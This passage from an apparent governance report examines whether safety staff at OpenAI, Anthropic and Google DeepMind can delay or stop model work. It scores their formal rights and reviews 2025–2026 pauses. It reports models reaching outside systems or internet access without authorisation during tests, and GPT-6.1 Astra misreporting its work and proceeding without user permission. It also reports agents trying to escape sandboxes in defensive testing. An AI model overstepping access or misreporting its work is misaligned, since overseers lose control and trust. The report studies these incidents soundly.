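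OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical threshold, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Axios reported that the framework required the slowdown, but in early August OpenAI had found only that it could not rule out the Critical level. It did not make a definite finding until 1 September, after it had introduced new security requirements, restarted the largest run, and concluded that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release.

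The framework probably made it easier to argue for a pause, because everyone involved knew that a definite finding would trigger the stricter rule. But nothing public suggests that anyone had to use the rule against an executive who wanted to continue.

OpenAI said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes the research time lost to the pause, which may have cost much more.

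Employees may also have influenced the decision by leaving or threatening to leave. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Heidecke, Agarwal and Achiam had already left, as had Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, after less than a year in the job. If Freedman is right, safety-minded employees had some real authority, even though no written rule gave it to them. But that influence lasts only while the company needs them and enough of them are prepared to resign.

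### The September pause and its end

OpenAI paused work again in September, after a research model gained internet access it was not supposed to have. This pause covered reinforcement learning and internal use of the company's most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards," according to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*.

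OpenAI resumed the work on 1 October, 11 days after pausing it, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company did not disclose the restart until 23 October, so for about three weeks outsiders could have believed the work was still paused.

OpenAI used the pause to test its defences by having teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but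 the two organisations had not verified this.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in August that a good pause should last as long as a company needs to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than for a fixed time. OpenAI's September condition fits that description, but OpenAI itself wrote the condition, tested its progress and decided when it had done enough.

Safety staff may have ordered the first stop in September under the August rule on pausing an activity after a serious alert, but OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed whether they did. The rule covers only the activity that set off the alert, so someone with wider authority probably ordered the pause for all of the most capable models.

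How the pause hurt OpenAI is publicly known only in general terms. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay that Altman and Brockman published on 30 November, acknowledged that the pause had put the company at a competitive disadvantage, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. The essay called for common safety standards, partly so that developers who put safety first would not fall behind those who didn't.

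### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, during that pause, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* noted that GPT-6.1 Astra was not the model involved in the September incident, so this was a separate decision.

Researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The new model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

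Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, publicly explained the decision, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar," according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authority and making it persist when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was more persistent than earlier models, which made it more useful but may also have made it more likely to exceed its authority.

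Safety staff came closer to visibly stopping a release in this case than in any other. But OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed who decided, or whether the SAG made a recommendation. Jain may have made the decision with Altman's agreement, or may have recommended it and then explained it. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, saying the model would not have been good for users.

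OpenAI also has not disclosed which written right, if any, it used to shelve the model, and the Preparedness Framework may not have been the reason. The framework's 2025 thresholds cover dangerous abilities rather than misleading a user about a finished task, although that could weaken safeguards that depend on the model behaving well. An executive could have shelved the model on ordinary authority, as they might shelve one that wrote poor code. In November, OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

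The decision stopped a launch planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company had been expected to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. OpenAI announced the decision the day before its developer conference. But it was still selling GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old, and hoped to train future models from the same base. The case therefore gives little indication of what would happen if researchers objected to a model that the company badly needed.

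On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for the safety documents that the company thinks developers should have to produce before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to thezvi, the guidelines provide for dissents and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. If OpenAI made all three approvals compulsory, training would also need its head of safety's approval, which the 2025 framework does not require. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the guidelines, and it does not appear to have disclosed whether these three people approved the restart three days later.

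### Anthropic's precaution and its partial pause

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. Its policy required these safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this. It applied the safeguards as a precaution because the model had improved so much that the company could no longer rule it out. OpenAI used similar reasoning for Astra 15 months later.

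Under version 2.2 of the RSP, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the RSO, Jared Kaplan, had the authority to make this determination. It is not public who first argued for the precaution or whether the two men disagreed. The precaution is not known to have delayed the release. The filters presumably used some computing power and blocked some harmless questions from biologists, but Anthropic does not appear to have published figures for either.

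About a week before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard it was about to apply. The new wording excluded theft by sophisticated insiders, such as employees with unusual access to the company's systems. The change may have been justified, because such insiders are very hard to stop. But it also made the standard easier to meet just before the company had to meet it, so the power to amend the standard mattered as well as the power to apply it.

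In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after the company gave them internet access by mistake. In August, it reported that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

Two weeks before that report, Anthropic had sounded less worried. According to Axios, the company said in mid-August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had swapped their usual roles. Anthropic's two statements are compatible, because a company can stop its riskiest exercises and continue to train the same model in safer ones. But someone who read only the earlier statement could have underestimated how much work Anthropic was prepared to stop.

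Anthropic acted because of the July incidents, but it does not appear to have disclosed who proposed the halts, who ordered them, under what authority, or what they cost. The RSO has no separate power to halt training, so executives or security managers may have used their ordinary authority. Safety staff could no longer cite a general promise to pause, because Anthropic had dropped it in February.

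The cost of the broader pause on releases that Amodei announced on 30 November will depend on how long it lasts and whether competitors release better models in the meantime.

### Three cases at Google DeepMind

The known cases at Google DeepMind concern late or limited disclosure more than delayed work. The company made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 but did not publish the model card, a summary of the model's tests and limits, until about three weeks later. The card gave few details of the tests for severe risks, and fuller documentation followed. In August, a group of British politicians accused the company of breaking an international commitment to be open about safety testing. Google said it had kept its commitments.

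The approval clause in the 2025 Frontier Safety Framework would not have helped an employee who wanted the documents published before the model was released. The clause covered general release, and Google called this version experimental. It also applied only to models that had reached a Critical Capability Level, and Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not. Google has not disclosed whether any safety employee objected to the timing or who decided to go ahead. Its late publication drew criticism but is not known to have delayed the product.

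An incident occurred during a Google test of Gemini in May 2026, but Google did not confirm it until September. Before then, outsiders had no reason to ask whether Google's safety staff had wanted a pause. The Korea Times lists Google, Anthropic and Meta among the companies whose AI systems had penetrated other companies' systems during tests. Google does not appear to have disclosed who reported its incident, who decided how to respond, or whether any work stopped.

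Google restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon at its first release in autumn 2026. A company may limit a release to watch for misuse, but it may also lack the chips to serve everyone or want feedback from important customers first. No safety employee is known to have asked for this restriction, so it isn't evidence of their authority. OpenAI explained its restriction on Astra more clearly, saying that it initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers as one of its protections against misuse.

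### Who used a formal right

The table gives the answers to the four questions. It leaves out Anthropic's November pause, which had only just begun.

| Case | Who raised the concern | Who decided | Written right | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Members of the safety team | OpenAI's leadership | Final decision under the Preparedness Framework | No delay |
| OpenAI's summer pauses, 2026 | Not disclosed; an incident and tests of Astra prompted them | Not disclosed | In part, the framework's rule on Critical models | "Great cost and delays"; no total disclosed |
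| OpenAI's September pause, 2026 | Not disclosed; an incident prompted it | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 11 days of paused work and a competitive cost |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Researchers who tested it | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | The planned October launch |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Not disclosed | The chief executive and the RSO, under the policy | Joint determination under RSP 2.2 | Not disclosed |
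| Anthropic's halts, summer 2026 | Not disclosed; incidents prompted them | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Several weeks of paused work; no total disclosed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Outside critics; no employee disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Criticism, but no known delay |
| Gemini test incident, May 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

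No safety employee is known to have used a formal right to delay or stop work in any of these nine cases. Kaplan's part in the Claude Opus 4 decision comes closest, but he was also chief science officer, and he used his right by approving the release with extra safeguards.

If the companies followed their written rules, executives made the decision in two of the nine cases, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4. They probably also made OpenAI's three decisions in 2026. Too little is public to say who decided the other four cases.

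Safety staff still had some influence. Tests of Astra contributed to OpenAI's summer pauses, and researchers' findings led to the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. But management is not known to have disagreed with them in either case. In the only case with a reported conflict between safety staff and the launch schedule, that of GPT-4o, OpenAI kept to the schedule.

### The selection problem

The decisions that become public are not a representative sample of the decisions these companies make, so they can make safety staff look more or less powerful than they are.

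Suppose safety staff at one company object to ten releases in a year. All the numbers here are invented:

- in four cases, the developers fix the fault before an executive hears of it;
- in two, the safety officer refuses to sign and the company quietly moves the launch date;
- in three, the chief executive overrules the objection;
- in one, the chief executive agrees to a delay and announces it.

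Outsiders see only one objection, which succeeded, so they might conclude that safety staff always get their way, when in fact they do seven times out of ten. Outsiders also miss both times the officer used her formal right. If a former employee then tells a newspaper about one of the overruled objections, the apparent success rate falls from 100 to 50 percent, though nothing inside the company has changed.

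Cases usually become public because someone has a reason to disclose them. A company may announce a pause that makes it look careful, especially when regulators and investors are watching. Employees who lost an argument may talk to reporters, as some did about GPT-4o, and a break-in at another company may force a disclosure. People have little reason to disclose a quiet veto. The safety officer has to keep working with the developers she refused, and the company doesn't want customers to know that it nearly sold them an unsafe model. Outsiders won't notice a delay if the company never announced a launch date.

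The absence of a known refusal by Anthropic's RSO is therefore weak evidence either way about the force of the right.

Anthropic's RSO could have refused a release, or a Google DeepMind governance body could have rejected a safety case, without outsiders hearing of it. At OpenAI, the SAG had no veto under the 2025 framework, but outsiders may not know how often it advised against a release or how often the chief executive went ahead anyway. OpenAI has to document the SAG's recommendations, so it could publish those two numbers each year without revealing anything about a particular model.

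## Whether Anthropic's founding produced formal power or a different culture

Seven people founded Anthropic in 2021, and Obsolete describes the company as the work of an earlier wave of safety staff leaving OpenAI. It is natural to expect founders with that background to have given their safety staff more formal authority than rivals did. For that to be true, four premises have to hold:

1. Anthropic's safety staff have stronger written rights than those at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.
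2. Those rights belong to safety staff, not to founders, directors or trustees.
3. The rights hold when using them is costly.
4. The difference comes from the founding, not from law, company size or ownership.

If one of these fails, a narrower claim may still be true. For example, if the rights are stronger but a founder holds them, the founding gave power to founders who care about safety rather than to safety staff.

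### Scoring the written rights

The table scores each company from 0 to 3 on the five features this report compares. A company gets 0 if it has disclosed no relevant right or arrangement, or if the arrangement leaves safety staff dependent on the people they check. It gets 1 if safety staff can only advise or the terms are vague, 2 if a written right has a serious gap, and 3 if the right would work even when an executive opposed it. Rights that belong only to directors or trustees don't count.

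| Feature | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of a release | 2: the RSO approves relevant deployments, but no rule settles a deadlock | 1: the SAG recommends, and the chief executive may decide without it | 1: a governance body must accept the safety case, but the framework doesn't name it |
| Named officer | 2: the RSO has six written duties, but no protection from dismissal | 1: two heads of safety teams may propose changes to one framework | 1: known people led the councils in 2025, but none answered for the framework |
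| Reporting line | 0: an alignment lead reported to the chief science officer in 2024; the evaluators' manager is undisclosed | 0: safety teams report to research leaders | 1: a Google safety group sits outside DeepMind, but no known rule makes it review models |
| Staff and computing power | 1: the RSO oversees "sufficient" resources, with no amount promised | 1: covered work must include monitoring, but testers have no guaranteed share | 0: no known commitment |
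| Escalation | 2: the board hears of every report, but only breaches of the RSP qualify | 2: any safety concern qualifies, but Compliance decides whether it reaches the SSC | 1: broad rules with deadlines, described only in survey answers |
| Total out of 15 | 7 | 5 | 4 |

Anthropic leads by only two points, and no company scores a 3. Adding up the scores also treats the features as interchangeable, but a good hotline can't make up for having no one who can refuse a release. Anthropic still leads on approval alone, by one point.

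The first premise is about safety staff, whose written rights are somewhat stronger at Anthropic than at OpenAI. The best objection is that the table leaves out OpenAI's strongest safeguard, the SSC, which can halt a release outright. No comparable body at Anthropic can do that in an ordinary case, so someone asking which company is likelier to stop a dangerous model might prefer OpenAI's arrangements. But the SSC consists of directors, and an employee who convinces them to halt a release is relying on the directors' power.

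The comparison with Google DeepMind is much less certain, because scoring an undisclosed arrangement as zero means assuming it doesn't exist. If each score resting on missing information could instead be as high as 3, Anthropic's total would lie between 7 and 12, since it hasn't disclosed who manages its evaluators or what resources they can count on. OpenAI's would lie between 5 and 7, since its resources are the main unknown and its other arrangements are on record. Google DeepMind's would lie between 4 and 15. Anthropic would still score at least as high as OpenAI, but Google DeepMind could be the weakest of the three or the strongest.

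### What outside raters found

The Future of Life Institute's latest *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) puts the companies in the same order. It gives Anthropic a C+ overall (2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0), OpenAI a C (2.28) and Google DeepMind a C (2.01). For governance and accountability, their grades are B, C and C-.

Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used public documents and answers to a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all returned. Each expert gave a letter grade for every area in their expertise and could choose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the areas to get the overall grade.

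Anthropic's B in governance is limited evidence of power over releases, because three of the four indicators concern whistleblowing and the fourth concerns the company's legal structure. The institute assesses decision rights mostly under safety frameworks, where it looks at who owns each risk and who oversees the owner. The gap between the companies is much smaller there, with a B- for Anthropic, a C+ for OpenAI and a C for Google DeepMind, and that grade also covers how they identify, measure and treat risks. The experts credited Anthropic with the RSO post and outside reviews. They wanted OpenAI to remove its leadership's ability to override the SAG, and they couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives.

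The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't easily tell a company that does little from one that discloses little, which is also why Google DeepMind has a wide range above. It has to assume that official reports are truthful, and it warns that focusing on documents may undervalue safety culture. It also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI moved its safety teams under research and before the summer's pauses.

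SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, rates only the companies' published safety frameworks. It assesses how each company identifies risks, sets thresholds, treats risks and assigns responsibility for them. TIME reported in July 2025 that SaferAI had given Anthropic 35 percent, OpenAI 33 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent. Those scores predate the 2026 rewrites, and SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. A company can score well on this kind of rating with a well-written policy that its executives ignore. SaferAI's ratings also aren't a fully independent check on the institute's grades, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence, although its own panel did the scoring.

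### A co-founder in the safety post

The second premise is weaker. Four of Anthropic's seven points depend on the RSO, who is probably still Jared Kaplan, a co-founder whose main job is research. If a post held by a co-founder doesn't count as safety staff, Anthropic's approval score drops to 1, because the specialists who draft and criticise Risk Reports can only recommend. Its score for a named officer drops to 0, and so does its score for resources, which the RSO oversees. Only the escalation score stays the same, because any employee can report a breach.

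Anthropic then drops from first place to last, and OpenAI leads. Google DeepMind keeps its point for named officers even though Shane Legg is a co-founder, because Helen King also led a council.

| Way of counting | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-founder's post counts; undisclosed arrangements score 0 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Co-founder's post excluded; undisclosed arrangements score 0 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
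| Co-founder's post counts; undisclosed arrangements unknown | 7 to 12 | 5 to 7 | 4 to 15 |
| Co-founder's post excluded; undisclosed arrangements unknown | 3 to 9 | 5 to 7 | 4 to 15 |

Anthropic's loss of first place is a more robust result than its fall to last place, which one more point would turn into a tie with Google DeepMind.

The right to refuse a deployment belongs to Kaplan's post, whoever holds it. If he stepped down and a biosecurity expert replaced him, she would inherit that right without any change to the policy, which is why the first row of the table is worth including. But both known holders of the post have been co-founders, and the policy doesn't require the next one to be a safety specialist. A newly appointed expert would also lack much of what makes Kaplan's refusal credible, such as his status as a co-founder.

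That seat gives real power, though less than the founders' combined share of the votes suggests. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, a minor outlet's account of the final prospectus, reports that the founders' company holds 50.1 percent of general votes and casts them as a majority of the seven founders decides. If they can't form a majority, the votes generally follow the split among ordinary shareholders. Dario and Daniela Amodei therefore need at least two more founders to control the block, and Kaplan has one vote in seven. No safety employee outside the founding group has a vote on how the block is cast.

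The trustees may be weaker than their power over the board implies. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which would give the final say to the founders and a workforce most of whom don't work on safety. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Anthropic's founding gave much more power to people who say they care about safety than to those whose job it is.

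### When a refusal is expensive

The third premise has hardly been tested. None of the publicly known delays and pauses involved a safety employee using a written right against an executive who wanted to go ahead, so nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the RSO's right would survive such a dispute.

Kaplan's finances make it a demanding test. Financial Express lists him as holding 242,351,170 Class A shares at the end of September 2026, including certain stock options. If delaying a model lowered the share price by $1, his holding would lose roughly $242 million in value. He might well accept that loss, and someone so rich may care little about another million. But a bank would not normally ask someone with so large a stake in new lending to decide whether a loan is safe.

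Anthropic seems to have prepared investors for losses of this kind. NDTV Profit reports that the company warned them its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even at the expense of near-term shareholder value. The warning makes it harder for shareholders to complain later that they weren't told, but it doesn't commit anyone to a delay. Mowshowitz read the filing as playing down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also took it to mean that Anthropic wouldn't slow frontier AI development on its own.

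A month later, and only 11 days after its shares began trading, Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models, apparently without waiting for its rivals. That counts in its favour and is a reason not to treat a prospectus as a forecast. But nobody is known to have forced the pause on Amodei, so it didn't test whether anyone else has the authority to stop him.

The February 2026 rewrite is the main evidence against the premise. In it, Anthropic removed its general commitment to pause, before it had reached the levels at which that commitment would have been hardest to keep. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided pledges to pause, and its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". On this point, Anthropic's founding did not make it behave differently from its competitors. The premise remains unproven, but it has not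 failed outright, because the RSO's right of approval survived the rewrite.

### Other explanations for the difference

Asking which explanations apply to only one company helps test the fourth premise. California's safety law and the European code cover all three companies, so they can't explain why only Anthropic has an RSO. Anthropic also promised to create the post in September 2023, two years before California passed its law. Law explains more about OpenAI, where two attorneys general made the SSC's power over releases a condition of the company's restructuring.

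Ownership is a stronger rival explanation. Google has owned DeepMind since 2014, and a research unit of a large company can't easily give one of its scientists the right to block a product the parent wants to sell. Anthropic's founders had no parent company to ask. If DeepMind had stayed independent, it might have created a similar post.

The difference in size between OpenAI and Anthropic seems too small to explain why only one of them has a co-approval right, since OpenAI had only about twice as many employees in early 2026. Size could still matter, because a single senior scientist can follow every important release at a company with a few hundred employees. At a company with many products, the work spreads across committees, and it becomes natural for a committee to advise and an executive to decide.

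The most serious objection is that the other two companies also had founders who talked about safety. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Legg was warning about the dangers of advanced AI before he helped found DeepMind. If a safety-minded founding reliably produced rights for safety staff, all three companies should have them. One could reply that Anthropic's founders learned from working at OpenAI, which is plausible but hard to check from a single case.

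The founding probably explains why Anthropic wrote its rules first and why it required the RSO's signature. Founders who expected commercial pressure might well want a policy that bound their own company. The founders' continued ownership explains why the arrangement has lasted. The two causes are hard to separate while the same seven people control the company.

### Who leaves and where they go

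Even if the formal difference is small, Anthropic's safety staff might still have more influence because their colleagues and managers share their worries. Culture here means what people at a company expect of one another without a rule. Outsiders can't observe it directly, but they can look at who stays, who leaves and what former employees say.

SignalFire, a venture capital firm, reported in 2025 that 80 percent of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind and 67 percent at OpenAI. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as from Anthropic to OpenAI. These figures are consistent with the idea that people who join Anthropic find what they hoped for.

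SignalFire's retention figures fit other explanations as well. Staff tend to stay at a company whose shares are rising fast, as Anthropic's were. Google DeepMind came within two points of Anthropic despite having a different history and owner, so a safety-minded founding can't be necessary for keeping staff. The figures also cover employees generally, so a company could score well by keeping its engineers happy even if its safety researchers left in frustration.

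The moves of individual safety researchers mostly favour Anthropic. Jan Leike went there from OpenAI in May 2024. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led its alignment work, followed in August. He said on leaving that OpenAI's leaders supported alignment research, so his move wasn't a protest. By February 2025 he had left Anthropic for Thinking Machines, the start-up of OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. Obsolete reported that Lilian Weng, who led safety at OpenAI, also joined Murati rather than Anthropic. In 2026, Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic to run preparedness at OpenAI.

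Leike's departure is the clearest evidence of a difference in culture. He said publicly that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". His claim is supported by accounts of how little computing power his Superalignment team received. His complaint was about priorities, which a sign-off right alone would not have settled. His move to Anthropic suggests that he expected better priorities there, although he had not yet worked at the company.

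Miles Brundage was less convinced that the problem was unique to OpenAI. When he resigned from the company in October 2024, he wrote that neither it "nor any other frontier lab", which included Anthropic, was ready for artificial general intelligence. He said he was leaving partly because of limits on what he could publish.

Anthropic has had departures too. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter warning that the world was in peril from several connected crises, including AI. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both in himself and in the organisation, and that people there faced constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. He didn't accuse Anthropic of breaking a particular rule. The letter came about two weeks before the company dropped its general promise to pause, but he didn't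 publicly connect the two.

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, quit in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill all humans, according to NDTV. KSL.com's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes that Anthropic has also said its technology could one day cure cancer or kill up to eight billion people, but unlike Coxon, it is still building that technology. Mowshowitz mentions in *AI #195* that Coxon has pledged to donate his equity, which makes it hard to dismiss his warning as self-interested.

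The resignations are evidence against the simple account that OpenAI lost its concern for safety while Anthropic kept it. Leike said OpenAI didn't give safety enough priority, while Sharma said Anthropic's staff had the right values but found them hard to act on. Sharma's complaint is milder, but it is close to what one would expect at a company that relies more on shared values than on rights. People who resign are also not a representative sample of staff, because satisfied employees rarely publish their reasons for staying.

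Current employees are poor witnesses for a different reason. Those whose managers welcome criticism can safely say so in public, but the others have good reason to keep quiet until they leave. Holden Karnofsky, for example, publicly defended Anthropic's new policy, but he had advocated it, so outsiders can learn little from his openness about how the company treats opponents. Staff at Google DeepMind have dissented more visibly. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers cited employees' objections to military contracts there and complaints of retaliation. They also cited an alleged firing at OpenAI, and found that neither Google DeepMind's nor OpenAI's record matched its whistleblowing policy.

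Visible dissent is also ambiguous, since it may mean that staff feel safe enough to speak or that nobody listened when they spoke privately. An anonymous survey of safety staff at all three companies would be far more informative. The questions could cover how often each person had objected to a decision in the past year, who heard the objection, what changed, and what happened to the objector afterward.

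### How a shared outlook becomes authority

Like the superior in Aghion and Tirole's model, a chief executive who fears the same disasters as his testers will tend to accept their advice even though he could refuse it. Suppose he delays a launch whenever

*wH > C*

where *H* is the expected harm that the testers have identified, *C* is what the delay would cost the company, and *w* is the weight he gives to harm compared with money. If *H* is 10 and *C* is 6, an executive with a *w* of 1 delays the launch, because 10 is more than 6. One with a *w* of 0.5 goes ahead, because 5 is less than 6. The testers have the same rights under both men, and only the first gives them real authority.

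A shared outlook also affects decisions lower in the company. A developer who expects her colleagues to be appalled by a careless launch will fix a fault before any reviewer sees it, so no objection is recorded. Employees who care strongly about safety can also threaten to leave, as some may have done at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. The threat is more effective at a company that deliberately recruits such people, because it could lose more of them at once.

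This kind of influence has an advantage over a written right because a worried colleague can raise problems that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. It can also take effect earlier than an RSO's power to refuse a deployment that comes up for approval, since a researcher who shares the safety team's concerns can abandon a risky experiment before it needs anyone's approval.

The weakness is that it depends on *C* staying small. If the delay cost 12 instead of 6, the executive with a *w* of 1 would launch the model, although neither his values nor the danger had changed. A written right could still hold if its holder bore little of that cost. A safety officer with a fixed salary would see the same harm of 10 but would have no loss of 12 to weigh against it. This is why it matters who the RSO is. If the right goes to a founder with 242 million shares, a second person has to approve the launch,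 but that person has the same incentives as the executive.

### Growth and the stock market

Growth can weaken a culture even if every original employee keeps the same views. Suppose a company has 500 employees, 400 of whom would support a colleague who wanted to stop a launch. It then hires another 1,500, half of whom would do the same. The share of supporters falls from 80 to 57.5 percent, and in a newly formed product team it might be much lower. A tester who could once rely on most colleagues in a meeting would have to start persuading them.

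Anthropic says the strict requirements in its original policy made the importance of safeguards clear to a large and growing organisation. A new engineer could understand that a launch had to wait without sharing the founders' fears. Since February 2026, the company has relied partly on its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which contains public goals rather than hard commitments, and it promises to grade itself on them. A bad published grade could push executives to act, but only if it embarrasses them, so the roadmap depends on the culture that the older requirements helped to maintain.

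The stock market listing makes delaying a model more expensive, but it gives outside investors few ways to punish a delay. The founders' votes and the trust's control of a board majority prevent them from replacing management over a late model. Pressure will more likely come from employees who own shares. They can now check the price every day, and a postponed release may cost them money they had planned to spend on a house. A safety researcher who asks for another month of tests is therefore asking her colleagues to share that financial risk.

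At the top, the founders' outlook has more protection. Their special voting share survives any sale of new stock. According to Libnanews, it lapses only if there are fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days and another 450 days then pass, or in a few other events such as the dissolution of their company. Anthropic would therefore have about a year and a half to adjust once the number of founders fell below three. After that, ordinary shareholders would elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. KSL.com reports that the board would also divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow any attempt to take it over.

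These provisions protect control of the company but give none of it to safety staff. If the founders leave and an ordinary executive becomes RSO, the policy will still require the RSO's approval for relevant deployments. But that executive will not have a founder's vote or standing with the staff, and the board can rewrite the policy after consulting the trust.
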